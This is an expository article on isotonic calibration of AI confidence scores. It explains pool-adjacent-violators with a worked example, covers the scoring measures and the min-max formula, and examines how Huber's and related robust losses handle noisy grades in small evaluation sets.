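# Isotonic calibration of AI confidence scores and the effect of Huber's loss on small, noisy evaluation sets

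## What isotonic calibration is and how pool-adjacent-violators works

Isotonic calibration is a statistical method for correcting an AI system's confidence scores. Many systems give each answer a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be right, and these scores are often too high or too low. The method sorts already graded answers by score and fits a step function that never decreases to the grades. The height of each step is the share of answers in that range that were right, and this share replaces the raw score for later answers. The method assumes only that a higher score never goes with a lower chance of being right. Statisticians developed the fitting procedure in the 1950s, and machine-learning researchers adopted it around 2002. Because the fit is based entirely on the grades, its quality depends on how many grades there are and how many grades are wrong.

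### Confidence scores and calibration

The raw number is the *confidence score*. If a language model answering a multiple-choice question gives option B a probability of 0.85, its confidence score for that answer is 0.85. For a longer answer, the score can come from the probabilities the model gives to each token (a word or piece of a word) as it writes. Multiplying these gives a probability for the whole answer, and researchers often take the *T*-th root for an answer of *T* tokens so that long answers do not score low merely for being long. A user can instead ask the model to state its confidence, as in "I am 80% sure". Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, add looser signals, such as hedging or refusing to answer. They warn that these signals are not interchangeable, because one model can have well-calibrated token probabilities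 but badly calibrated statements of confidence, while another has the reverse. Isotonic calibration can start from any score that ranks answers, but a correction fitted to one kind of score may not be right for another.

A model is *calibrated* if, among the answers to which it gives probability *p*, a share *p* is right. Write *Y* = 1 for a right answer and *Y* = 0 for a wrong one, and *f*(*X*) for the probability attached to the answer. Then the condition is

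$$\mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid f(X)\,] = f(X).$$

If a coding assistant gives 200 patches a confidence score of 0.9 and 180 of them pass their tests, it is calibrated at that level. Calibration is a property of groups of answers, and it is separate from accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense give the example of a model that always reports 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. That model is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help in deciding which answers to check.

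Calibration makes a confidence score usable in decisions. Suppose a help-desk bot loses four points for sending a wrong answer and one point for holding back a right one. Gao, Parameswaran and Peng (2017), in *On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting*, prove that if a calibrated probability is the only information available, the best policy is to treat it as the true probability. The bot should therefore send an answer whenever the probability that it is right is at least 4/(4+1) = 0.8. The same paper shows that when practically every input is unique, no test on a finite sample can establish that the stated probabilities are close to the true probability for each input. Calibration is a weaker requirement that can be checked on a finite sample.

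The *calibration set* is the graded items on which a developer fits the *calibration map*, the function from confidence score to corrected probability. These items are kept apart from the ones used to test the map, so a team with 500 graded customer questions might fit on 300 and test on the other 200. The calibration set must also be separate from the data that trained the model. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005), in *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting*, explain that boosted decision trees are flexible enough to rank every negative training example below every positive one, so an isotonic fit on those examples would return only zeros and ones. Using separate data avoids this, provided the data resemble the cases the model will meet later. A map fitted on school arithmetic would not be reliable for users' questions about tax law.

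### Brier score, log loss and ECE

Three measures of quality recur in the literature on calibration. The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between the probability and the outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat p_i - y_i)^2 .$$

If a chatbot gives an answer a confidence of 0.8, that answer adds 0.04 to the sum of squared errors if it is right and 0.64 if it is wrong. *Log loss* is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome. At the same confidence, it is 0.22 for a right answer and 1.61 for a wrong one. A wrong answer with a confidence of 1.0 has an infinite log loss.

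Both are *proper scoring rules*, meaning that their expected value is lowest when the forecast equals the true probability. If a model answers some type of question correctly 70% of the time, a forecast of 0.7 has an expected Brier score of 0.21, while an overconfident forecast of 0.9 has a worse expected score of 0.25.

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) measures calibration alone. The evaluator sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin *B* by its number of answers:

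$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr| .$$

If a model's answers in the 0.8 to 0.9 bin have an average confidence of 0.85 and 70% of them are right, that bin has a gap of 0.15. Expected calibration error (ECE) has two well-known faults. A model can get an ECE of zero by giving every answer the same probability, equal to its overall accuracy. ECE also depends on where the evaluator puts the bin edges, and papers seldom justify that choice.

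All three measures require only a score and a grade for each answer, and most benchmarks already supply the grade, but developers rarely report these measures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in the public reports for nine model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 did include some.

### The isotonic problem and the algorithm that solves it

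Sort the *n* graded answers by confidence, so that $p_1 \le p_2 \le \dots \le p_n$. Let $y_i$ be the grade of answer *i* (1 or 0) and $w_i$ a positive weight, usually 1. *Isotonic regression* under squared loss looks for the numbers $r_1,\dots,r_n$ that solve

$$\min_{r}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,(y_i-r_i)^2 \quad\text{such that}\quad r_1\le r_2\le\dots\le r_n .$$

Without the ordering condition, the solution would be $r_i = y_i$, a perfect but useless fit. The condition doesn't fix the curve's shape, whereas Platt scaling, the main alternative, fits an S-shaped logistic curve with two parameters. An isotonic map can follow any non-decreasing pattern in the data, but this flexibility also lets it overfit a small set.

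The confidence scores affect the fit only by setting the order of the answers, and they don't appear in the sum. If the developer squares every score or takes its logarithm, the fitted values stay the same.

*Pool-adjacent-violators* (PAV) computes the solution by merging neighbouring answers that are out of order into *blocks*. A block is a run of answers that share one value.

1. Sort the answers by confidence and make each one a block of its own, with its grade as its value.
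2. Find two neighbouring blocks where the left one has the higher value. Merge them, and give the new block the weighted mean of the two values.
3. Compare the new block with its neighbours, and merge again if the order is still wrong.
4. Stop when the values nowhere fall from left to right. Every answer receives the value of its block.

When the left of two adjacent blocks has the higher mean, the algorithm merges them because the best non-decreasing fit gives both blocks the same value. Suppose a fit gave the right block a strictly higher value than the left. Then at least one of two things must be true: the left value is below the left block's mean, or the right value is above the right block's mean. Moving that value slightly towards its block's mean would lower the squared error and preserve the order, so the fit could not have been the best one. The shared value that minimises the squared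 error is the mean of the two blocks' combined answers. Once the answers are sorted, the whole procedure takes time proportional to *n*, as Berta, Bach and Jordan (2023) note in *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression*.

### Ten answers by hand

In this example, a question-answering model gives ten answers with confidences from 0.50 to 0.99, and six are right. The average confidence is 0.749, so the model is overconfident by about 15 percentage points. Each row of the table shows the block values after one merge.

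| Confidence | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Merge 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Merge 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Merge 3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Merge 4 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

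The algorithm starts from the left. The answers at 0.50 and 0.55 have values 0 and 1, which are in the right order. The answer at 0.60 has value 0, which is lower than the 1 at 0.55, so merge 1 combines those two answers into a block with value 1/2. The answer at 0.65 has value 0, which is below 1/2, so merge 2 adds it to the block. The block now has one right answer out of three, so its value is 1/3. Its left neighbour has value 0, so no further merge is needed on that side.

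The answers at 0.70 and 0.80 both have value 1, so they need no merging until the algorithm reaches the wrong answer at 0.85, which has value 0. Merge 3 pools the answers at 0.80 and 0.85 at 1/2. The answer at 0.70 still has value 1, which is now higher than the value to its right, so merge 4 pools all three answers at 2/3. This backward step, through which a wrong answer at 0.85 lowers the fitted value at 0.70, is the easiest part of the algorithm to overlook. The last three answers all have value 1. Some versions of the algorithm pool equal neighbours and others leave them separate, but the fitted values are the same.

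There is also a way to see the result at a glance. Plot the number of answers counted so far along the bottom and the number of right answers so far up the side, then pull a string taut underneath the points. In the example the string touches (0, 0), (1, 0), (4, 1), (7, 3) and (10, 6). Its slopes are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, which are the fitted values. (The same geometry ties PAV to the convex hull of the ROC curve, a standard plot of how well scores separate right answers from wrong ones, as Fawcett and Niculescu-Mizil (2007), in *PAV and the ROC Convex Hull*, showed.)

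On these ten answers, the correction lowers the Brier score from 0.210 to 0.133 and the log loss from 0.590 to 0.382. No other non-decreasing map does better on either measure, even though the algorithm minimises only squared error. Jordan, Mühlemann and Ziegel (2019), in *Optimal solutions to the isotonic regression problem*, give a transparent proof that the PAV fit is optimal for every Bregman loss, the family of losses for which the mean is always the best single guess. This family includes squared error and, for right-or-wrong outcomes, log loss.

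Their argument works one level at a time. For a given level η, say 0.5, the fit should be at or above η from some answer onwards, and the best place to cut is where the sum of (η − *y*) over all answers from the cut to the end is smallest. In the example, that sum reaches its minimum of −2 when the cut falls just before the answer at 0.70, which is where the fit jumps from 1/3 to 2/3. Repeating this for every level gives the whole staircase. Each Bregman loss is a weighted mixture of these single-level problems, and the staircase solves all of them, so the weights do not matter. A developer fitting an isotonic map therefore gets the same result with the Brier score as with log loss, and would have to use a loss outside the Bregman family to change it.

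### Ties, weights and new scores

Tied scores are common, especially when a model states its confidence in round numbers. *Isotone Optimization in R* (de Leeuw, Hornik and Mair, 2009) describes three ways to handle them. The "primary" approach lets tied items take different fitted values, as long as these follow the order of the outcomes. The "secondary" approach forces tied items to share one value. The "tertiary" approach requires only that the means of the tied groups rise with the score. Calibration needs the secondary approach because the map has to return one probability for each score, such as 0.70. scikit-learn's *IsotonicRegression*, a widely used Python implementation, also follows this approach. PAV then starts with each group of tied answers as a single block whose value is the group's accuracy.

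Tied scores can have a surprisingly large effect on the fit. Suppose the model had rounded the 0.65 in the table to 0.70. The two answers at 0.70, one wrong and one right, would then start as a block with value 1/2. The answers at 0.55 and 0.60 would merge to 1/2, as before, and so would those at 0.80 and 0.85. The block values would no longer decrease anywhere, so the algorithm would stop. Moving one score by 0.05 would thus replace the separate fitted values of 1/3 and 2/3 with a single value of 1/2 from 0.55 to 0.85.

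Weights let some answers count more than others, for instance when a type of question is rarer in the calibration set than among real users. Each merge uses the weighted mean. If the wrong answer at 0.85 has weight 2, merging it with the answer at 0.80 gives 1/3 instead of 1/2. Adding the answer at 0.70 gives the block a final value of 2/4, or 1/2, instead of 2/3.

PAV assigns values only to the scores in the calibration set. A new answer's score will usually lie between two of them, so the developer has to choose a rule for assigning it a value. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana use a step function, which is constant over each block. scikit-learn interpolates linearly between neighbouring fitted scores. A new answer at 0.75 gets 2/3 under either rule because it lies inside a block. At 0.68, which lies between two blocks, a step function gives 1/3 or 2/3, depending on where in the gap it jumps,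 and linear interpolation gives 0.53.

For scores outside the range of the calibration set, scikit-learn returns NaN by default. The user can set it to raise an error instead, or to clip, which uses the fitted value at the nearest end of the range. In the example, clipping would give probability 0 to any answer with a confidence below 0.50 and probability 1 to any answer above 0.99.

Those extreme values can also cause problems for scores inside the range. Whenever the lowest-scored answer is wrong and the highest-scored answer is right, the staircase begins at exactly 0 and ends at exactly 1. The log loss then becomes infinite if even one later answer in the bottom block is right or one in the top block is wrong. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana kept their models from predicting exactly 0 or 1. Berta and colleagues use Laplace smoothing, which in its simplest form adds one imaginary right answer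 and one imaginary wrong answer to each block. The top block in the example, with three right answers out of three, would then have a value of 4/5.

### Perfect calibration on the fitted answers

Because the grades are zeros and ones, the mean of a block is the share of its answers that are right. The block from 0.55 to 0.65 has value 1/3 because one of its three answers was right. Each value the map gives therefore equals the share of right answers among those that receive it, so the fit always has zero calibration error on the data used to fit it. *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2021) describes the blocks as bins whose number and edges the algorithm determines.

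PAV removes the arbitrary choice of bins that ECE requires. In the example, the raw scores have an ECE of 0.149 with two bins split at 0.75, but 0.241 with bins of width 0.1. Dimitriadis and colleagues propose measuring miscalibration as the drop in the average score when PAV corrects the forecasts. Here the Brier score falls from 0.210 to 0.133, a drop of 0.077. They also measure the gain of the corrected forecasts over a constant forecast at the overall accuracy, which reflects how well the model's scores tell right answers from wrong ones. A constant forecast of 0.6 has a Brier score of 0.240, so the gain is 0.107.

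Berta and colleagues prove in a few lines that isotonic calibration gives zero calibration error on the data used to fit it. Their proof applies to any scheme that sorts answers into bins and replaces each score with the bin's accuracy, even if the bins are chosen at random, so the zero is not evidence about future answers. The value 0 at a confidence of 0.50 rests on one wrong answer, which is compatible with almost any true accuracy. The top block rests on three right answers, and a model whose true accuracy there was 0.7 would get all three right about a third of the time (0.7³ = 0.34). The figure of 0.077 also calls for caution, because this measure can't be negative and chance alone will usually push it above zero in a small set, even for a perfectly calibrated model.

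How well calibration carries over to new data depends on the sample size and how flexible the map is. Gao and colleagues define calibration error on a sample and in the population, and prove that the two converge when the family of candidate functions is not too rich. For one fixed classifier and fresh validation data, their bound on the gap shrinks roughly like $\sqrt{\log n / n}$. For the isotonic fit, Dimitriadis and colleagues draw on earlier theory to show that the mean squared error falls like $n^{-2/3}$ when scores are continuous and true accuracy rises smoothly with them. Halving the error then takes about 2.8 times as many graded answers. If the model uses only a few distinct scores, the error falls faster, like $1/n$, because each score soon has many answers.

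### The min-max formula

PAV is a procedure, and procedures are awkward to reason about. One would like to know how the value at a given answer depends on the grades without running through the merges. A formula from the 1950s, due to the statistician H. D. Brunk, does this. Let $\bar y_{i:j}$ be the average grade of answers *i* to *j* (weighted, if there are weights). Then the fitted value for answer ℓ is

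$$\hat r_\ell \;=\; \max_{i\le \ell}\ \min_{j\ge \ell}\ \bar y_{i:j} \;=\; \min_{j\ge \ell}\ \max_{i\le \ell}\ \bar y_{i:j}.$$

The calibrated score for answer ℓ depends on the accuracy of every run of neighbouring answers that includes ℓ. Each possible starting point has a lowest accuracy, taken over all possible ends, and the calibrated score is the highest of these. Taking the highest accuracy for each end first, and then the lowest of those, gives the same number.

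The answer at 0.70, the fifth of the ten, shows how this works. Runs that start there have accuracies of 1, 1, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and 5/6 as the end moves right, so the lowest is 2/3. For runs that start at 0.65, 0.60, 0.55 and 0.50, the lowest accuracies are 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/5. The highest of these five minimums is 2/3, the same value PAV gives.

The agreement follows from how PAV builds blocks. PAV merges two parts only when the left part's average is at least as high as the right part's, so any stretch from the start of a block averages at least the block's value, and any stretch that runs to its end averages at most that value. In the block with grades 1, 1, 0, the opening stretches average 1, 1 and 2/3, and the closing ones average 0, 1/2 and 2/3. For an answer in a block that runs from *a* to *b* and has value *v*, any run that starts at *a* and ends at or after the answer averages at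 least *v*, because it contains either an opening stretch of this block or the whole block plus later grades with a higher average. The run that ends at *b* averages exactly *v*. A run that starts anywhere else and ends at *b* averages at most *v*, because it is made up of closing stretches and whole blocks with values no higher than *v*. No other start therefore has a higher minimum average than *a*, and the result is *v*.

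Chatterjee and Ghoshal (2026), in *Pointwise Minmax Representations for Total Variation Denoising on Graphs*, point out that the minmax formula is useful in proofs because it turns a fit that depends on all the data at once into explicit local averages. PAV is far quicker for computing the fit. The formula shows, for example, that changing a grade from 0 to 1 can never lower a fitted value, because the change raises some of the averages and lowers none. Jordan and colleagues prove versions of the formula that use the median, or another summary of the grades, instead of the mean.

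### From success ratios to classifier scores

The pooling rule first appeared in a problem about repeated trials. In *An Empirical Distribution Function for Sampling with Incomplete Information*, Ayer, Brunk and colleagues (1955) considered a series of events whose probabilities are known to decrease, with a count of trials and successes for each. When two neighbouring success ratios contradict that order, the statistician replaces both with their total successes divided by their total trials, and repeats this until the order holds. They proved that the result is the maximum likelihood estimate, and remarked that an investigator might group the data this way by intuition. They applied the method to biological assays and the proximity fuze. Developers now use the same procedure as PAV, with answers of equal confidence as the trials, right answers as the successes, and the order reversed.

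Several people found the method at about the same time. According to De Leeuw, Hornik and Mair, Constance van Eeden defended a dissertation on the subject in Amsterdam in June 1958, and her supervisor said in his speech that he regretted that an American professor, Brunk, had published just before her. They count the work R. E. Miles and D. J. Bartholomew published in 1959 as another independent discovery.

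Machine learning adopted isotonic regression much later, after first using binning. In *Obtaining calibrated probability estimates from decision trees and naive Bayesian classifiers*, Bianca Zadrozny and Charles Elkan studied how to get usable probabilities from particular kinds of classifier, comparing ten methods on data from a 1998 data-mining contest. They used fixed bins in that study, which perform poorly when scores cluster at one end of the scale. Isotonic regression sets the bin edges from the data. *Transforming classifier scores into accurate multiclass probability estimates* (Zadrozny and Elkan, 2002) offered a calibration method for any classifier that can rank its examples, and tested it on direct marketing, text categorisation and digit recognition. Because PAV needs only a ranking, it is also easy to apply to a language model's stated confidence.

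Suppose the grader in the ten-answer example had mistakenly marked the answer at 0.99 as wrong. That answer would merge with the one at 0.95, giving a block value of 1/2, and then with the one at 0.90, giving 2/3. This single error would lower the mapped probability for the model's three most confident answers from 1 to 2/3. In a larger set, the same error might fall in a block of fifty and have little effect, but it could still fall in a block of three, because the developer controls only the size of the set and the algorithm determines the size of the blocks. Squared loss makes each block's value a mean, which every outlier shifts. Huber's loss, the best known of the losses that give outliers less influence, is quadratic for errors up to a threshold and linear beyond it. The remaining questions are how far a few wrong grades or a small calibration set can distort the merges, and whether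 fitting with a different loss would prevent it.

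## Mathematical results on Huber's loss for graded outcomes

Many evaluations award partial credit. A physics solution with the right method and an arithmetic slip may earn 0.8, and a summary may earn the share of required facts that it contains. Such a *graded score*, written $y_i$, can be any number from 0 to 1. The calibration map turns a confidence score into an expected graded score, and it is calibrated if the answers it maps to any given value, such as 0.7, earn that value on average. PAV needs no change for graded scores because it only has to average them. But a graded score can be far off if a grader skips a page or a marking script reads the wrong file.

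### How the threshold caps one item's pull

Suppose five answers in one block have graded scores of 0.80, 0.82, 0.78, 0.80 and 0.00. Their mean is 0.64, well below four of the five scores. Under squared loss, each score pulls the block's value towards itself in proportion to its distance from that value. At the mean, the zero's downward pull of 0.64 equals the combined upward pull of the other four scores.

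Huber's loss, which the statistician Peter Huber proposed in 1964, puts a ceiling on this pull. For an error $r = y - m$, where *m* is the block's value, the loss and its derivative are

$$\rho_\delta(r)=\begin{cases}\tfrac12 r^2 & |r|\le\delta\\[2pt] \delta|r|-\tfrac12\delta^2 & |r|>\delta\end{cases}\qquad\quad \psi_\delta(r)=\max(-\delta,\ \min(\delta,\,r)).$$

The derivative $\psi_\delta$ of Huber's loss equals the error when the error is between −δ and δ, and is capped at ±δ outside that range. The block's value is the *m* at which the derivatives for its scores sum to zero. An estimate found by minimising a sum of losses in this way is called an *M-estimator*. With δ = 0.1, the score of zero contributes only −0.1, so the condition is (3.20 − 4*m*) − 0.1 = 0, which gives *m* = 0.775. Replacing the zero with 0.60 would give the same result, because 0.60 is also more than 0.1 below *m*.

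Whether Huber's value of 0.775 is a better estimate than the mean of 0.64 depends on why the answer scored zero. If the zero is a grading error and the answer deserved about 0.80, Huber's value is too low by 0.025 and the mean is too low by 0.16. If the model really does fail completely on one answer in five at this level of confidence, the expected score is 0.64, and Huber's value is too high by 0.135. In this example, Huber's value has the lower expected squared error only if the chance of a grading error is above about 42%.

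The threshold sets the compromise. In the example the Huber value is 0.80 − δ/4 for any δ between about 0.03 and 0.64, so it slides from nearly the median (0.80) down to the mean. At δ = 0.64 the zero's error no longer exceeds the threshold, and the two losses agree. Bouafia, Philippe and Guérin (2026), in *Robust Posterior Projection for Bayesian Inference Under Order Restrictions*, prove this for whole isotonic fits: if no error of the squared-loss fit exceeds δ, that fit also minimises Huber's loss. (Their subject is archaeology, where the depth of a layer gives the order of the samples and the measured ages are noisy.)

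Because of this result, a default threshold can be too large to have any effect. *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence* (2026) describes 1.345 as a commonly used threshold. That number suits errors with a standard deviation of about one. Graded scores and fitted values both lie between 0 and 1, so no error can exceed 1, and fitting an isotonic map with δ = 1.345 is the same as ordinary isotonic regression. The usual remedy is to estimate the spread of the errors first and set the threshold to a multiple of it.

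Bouafia and colleagues also give an equivalent form of the Huber fit, which splits each observation into a rising baseline and a "spike" and penalizes the total size of the spikes. The spike is the part of the error beyond the threshold. In the example, the zero has an error of −0.775 and hence a spike of −0.675. Removing the spike changes the zero to 0.675, and the ordinary mean of 0.80, 0.82, 0.78, 0.80 and 0.675 is 0.775. So Huber's loss moves each far outlier to within δ of the curve and then averages as usual. The spikes also identify items to grade again, which would settle whether the zero was an error.

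### PAV with a different block value

PAV works for any convex loss, a result that Lim (2018), in *An Efficient Pruning Algorithm for Robust Isotonic Regression*, credits to Best, Chakravarti and Ubhaya. The only change is that each block's value is the M-estimate of its scores instead of their mean. The reason for merging still holds because, with a convex loss, moving a block's value towards its own minimiser never raises the loss.

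If the five answers are sorted by rising confidence and the zero comes last, the second and third scores (0.82 and 0.78) are out of order and merge at 0.80. The fourth score is also 0.80. The zero then merges with the fourth answer, but the scores 0.80 and 0.00 have no single Huber value. The gradients of their losses cancel at every point from 0.10 to 0.70, so every value in that range is equally good. All of these values are below 0.80, so the merging continues to the left. The block of four has the value 0.767, which is still below the first answer's 0.80, so the first answer merges too, and the final block of five has the value 0.775.

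Bouafia and colleagues show that this ambiguity survives in a block exactly when its scores can be divided into a lower and an upper group of equal total weight, with a gap of more than 2δ between them. Five equal weights can't be divided that way, but two or four can, so the problem arises most easily in small blocks. They resolve it by adding a very small quadratic penalty, which selects the Huber solution nearest the squared-loss fit. For a block containing only 0.80 and 0.00, it would select the mean, 0.40, so this version of Huber's loss gives no protection in a block of two.

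The cap also affects which answers join the block. Suppose two less confident answers come just before the five, with graded scores of 0.70 and 0.72. Under squared loss, the block's mean of 0.64 is below both scores, so the merging continues and all seven answers get 0.66. Under Huber's loss, the block's value of 0.775 is above both scores, so the two answers keep their own values. The single zero therefore lowers the fitted values of six other answers under squared loss but only four under Huber's loss, and by much less.

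Bouafia and colleagues prove that, under squared loss, raising one score among *n* equally weighted answers by *a* raises its own fitted value by at least *a*/*n* and at most *a*. Their proof uses the min-max formula, in which every average includes the altered item. Each average therefore rises by between *a*/*n* and *a*, and taking minimums and maximums preserves those limits. The effect on the fitted value thus keeps growing with the size of the error, whereas under Huber's loss it levels off, provided the block has enough other items to outweigh the bad one.

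### Convergence with symmetric errors

Álvarez and Yohai (2011) give the main theoretical treatment in *M-estimators for Isotonic Regression*. They assume the model $y_i = \mu(t_i) + u_i$, where $\mu$ is a rising curve and the errors $u_i$ are independent with a common distribution. For calibration, $t_i$ is the confidence score and $\mu$ is the true calibration map. They define the estimate by the min-max formula, with an M-estimate in place of each average, and study how it behaves at a point $t_0$ inside the range of $t$.

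Their results assume that the curve is smooth and strictly rising at $t_0$, that the density of the errors is continuous and symmetric about zero, and that the loss is symmetric, with a bounded derivative that never falls. Formally, the loss must also have two continuous derivatives. Huber's loss does not meet this condition at the threshold, but they point out that smooth functions can approximate it. The symmetry of the errors matters most because it makes the mean, the median and every Huber value coincide, so all the losses estimate the same curve and differ only in how noisy their estimates are.

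Under these conditions the error of the estimate shrinks like $n^{-1/3}$, the same rate as for squared loss, so the mean squared error again falls like $n^{-2/3}$. Even the shape of the limiting distribution is the same. The loss enters only through a scale factor, which depends on

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\psi(u)^2]}{\bigl(\mathbb{E}[\psi'(u)]\bigr)^2}.$$

Statisticians already knew this ratio from the simpler task of estimating one central value from repeated measurements. In the isotonic problem, the ratio is raised to the power 2/3, so the differences between losses are smaller. With normal errors, the median is 64% as efficient as the mean for estimating a single central value, but about 74% as efficient in an isotonic fit.

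Álvarez and Yohai checked the theory by simulation. In each of 500 repetitions, they drew samples of 100 and 500 points around the curve μ(*t*) = 10 + 5*t*² and estimated the curve at *t* = 0.5. The errors followed either a standard normal distribution or Student's distribution with three degrees of freedom, which produces many more extreme values. Their Huber threshold was 0.98 times a robust estimate of the errors' spread. The table gives the mean squared error multiplied by $n^{2/3}$, which should settle to a constant as the sample size *n* grows.

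| Errors | Sample size | Squared loss | Absolute loss | Huber's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100 | 1.93 | 2.38 | 2.04 |
| Normal | 500 | 1.85 | 2.67 | 2.11 |
| Normal | limit | 1.92 | 2.59 | 2.06 |
| Student | 100 | 3.78 | 2.89 | 2.86 |
| Student | 500 | 3.65 | 2.76 | 2.51 |
| Student | limit | 3.98 | 2.89 | 2.53 |

With normal errors and 100 points, Huber's loss is about 6% worse than squared loss. Chance could produce a gap of that size in 500 repetitions, but the theoretical limits, 1.92 and 2.06, differ by almost the same amount. With heavy-tailed errors, Huber's loss is 24% better at 100 points and 31% better at 500 points. Because the error falls slowly with *n*, these differences correspond to larger percentage differences in sample size. In the limit, using Huber's loss on normal errors has the same effect as losing a tenth of the sample, and using it on the heavy-tailed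 errors has the same effect as nearly doubling the sample.

### Influence and breakdown

The simulation spread its extreme errors evenly over the range. Grading errors may instead collect at one level of confidence, for instance if a model always reports 0.9 on a type of question that the marking script misreads. Álvarez and Yohai analyze the case where a small share ε of all the data sits at a single point and has a wrong value *y*\*.

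If the bad data lie at some other confidence level, the fitted value at $t_0$ does not change at all once ε is small enough, because the bad items affect only a narrow block around themselves. If they lie exactly at $t_0$, the bias satisfies

$$\text{bias}^2\;\approx\;\varepsilon\cdot\frac{2\,\mu'(t_0)\,\bigl|\psi_\delta\bigl(y^*-\mu(t_0)\bigr)\bigr|}{h(t_0)\,\Pr(|u|\le\delta)},$$

where *h* is the density of confidence scores. The bias is therefore of order √ε. For an ordinary M-estimate of one central value it is of order ε, which is much smaller when ε is small.

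The square root comes from the way a block grows. If the bad scores are too low, they start a block that spreads to the left until the upward pull of the good scores in it balances the downward pull of the bad ones. In a block of width *k*, the amount of good data is proportional to *k*, and so is the average amount by which the good scores exceed the value at the block's left edge. Their total pull therefore grows like *k*². The pull of the bad scores is proportional to ε, so the block stops at a width proportional to √ε, where the fitted value has fallen by the slope times that width.

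Suppose the true map has slope 1, confidence scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and nearly all good scores lie within 0.1 of the curve. If one item in a hundred is bad, and the bad items all share one confidence level and score 0.8 too low, the bias is about 0.045 with Huber's loss at δ = 0.1 and about 0.126 with squared loss. Huber's loss cuts the pull of each bad item to an eighth, but the bias falls only to about a third because it grows with the square root of both the pull and the share of bad items.

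Larger shares of bad data raise the question of *breakdown*: how much contamination could push the estimate arbitrarily far away? For a single central value the best M-estimators tolerate almost half. For evenly spread confidence scores Álvarez and Yohai prove that the isotonic version tolerates at least

$$\min\left\{\frac{t_0}{1+t_0},\ \frac{1-t_0}{2-t_0}\right\}.$$

This guarantee peaks at 1/3 in the middle of the range and falls towards zero at both ends. It is 9% at $t_0$ = 0.9 and 1% at $t_0$ = 0.99. The worst case again has all the bad data at $t_0$. If the bad values are far too high, only the good answers to the right can keep the estimate from rising, and there are few of those near the top of the range. If they are far too low, the good answers to the left have to keep it from falling. Graded scores are bounded, so for calibration the guarantee shows roughly when bad grades can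 outweigh good ones. It is weakest for the most confident answers, which are often the ones a developer wants to release without a human check.

### Small blocks and the ends of the range

The estimate is weak at the ends because PAV can leave an extreme score in a block of its own. If the most confident answer has a spuriously high graded score of 1.0, there is no lower score to its right, so PAV doesn't merge it with any other answer. The M-estimate for a block with one score is that score, whatever the loss. Statisticians call this the spiking problem. It also affects squared-loss isotonic regression, whose estimate at the very edge doesn't converge to the truth even with unlimited data.

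In *New designs to consistently estimate the isotonic regression*, Colubi, Dominguez-Menchero and Gonzalez-Rodriguez compared Álvarez and Yohai's robust estimator with ordinary isotonic regression by the largest error anywhere along the curve, which usually occurs at an end. On a straight line with 100 points and normal errors, the average largest error was 0.997 for the robust fit and 0.946 for the ordinary one. With Student errors of three degrees of freedom, the robust fit was better, at 1.319 against 1.493. It was slightly worse, at 0.437 against 0.402, with skewed errors that lie within fixed limits and pile up near both of them, as graded scores often do. They ran the robust method only 200 times because it was slow, so the small differences in favor of the ordinary fit are uncertain.

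Changing where the observations were taken reduced the largest error far more than changing the loss did. Colubi and colleagues took 11 of the 100 observations at each end of the range and kept the fitted values within limits based on the averages there. With normally distributed noise, this reduced the largest error to 0.523. A team with a fixed grading budget could do something similar by grading extra answers at the highest and lowest confidence scores.

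Block size also explains why, in an experiment on real data, Huber's loss reduced the error with seven input variables but not with one. Luss and Rosset (2018), in *Generalized Isotonic Regression*, fit isotonic models with several input variables. Their algorithm starts with one block and splits it, the reverse of PAV, and each block takes the value that minimises the chosen loss. They predicted miles per gallon for 392 cars, altered one car's figure to make it an outlier, and trained on two thirds of the cars. They set Huber's threshold to one standard deviation of the training responses. With seven variables, the mean squared error on the remaining cars was 18.91 for squared loss and 10.24 for Huber's loss. With one variable, it was 37.47 for squared loss and 38.48 for Huber's loss.

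Both sets of figures come from a single random split of the data and use the best stopping point for each method. The seven-variable fit made 95 splits among 261 cars, leaving an average of fewer than three cars per block, few enough for one outlier to dominate. The one-variable fit made three splits, so its blocks averaged more than sixty cars, which diluted the outlier under either loss. The one-variable result is the closer comparison for calibration, which has only the confidence score as input, although a small calibration set with many distinct scores can also produce tiny blocks.

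Huber's loss doesn't prevent overfitting. In Luss and Rosset's simulations with 0.5% outliers, the complete Huber fit in four dimensions had an average squared error of 90.83, and stopping the splits early reduced it to 22.93. Stopping early keeps the blocks large, and the good scores outweigh a bad one only in a large block.

### Losses that ignore far outliers

Huber's loss limits an outlier's influence but doesn't remove it, so the example gives 0.775 instead of 0.80. Other losses, such as Tukey's biweight, can remove it. The biweight's derivative is $r\,(1-(r/c)^2)^2$ for errors $r$ smaller in size than a cutoff *c* and zero for larger ones. With *c* = 0.3, the zero in the example has no influence, and the block's value is exactly 0.80. *A Sharper Computational Tool for L2E Regression* (Liu, Chi and Lange, 2022) uses a smoother version of this idea for isotonic and other constrained fits.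 Each item's weight shrinks exponentially with its squared error, at a rate the method estimates from the data.

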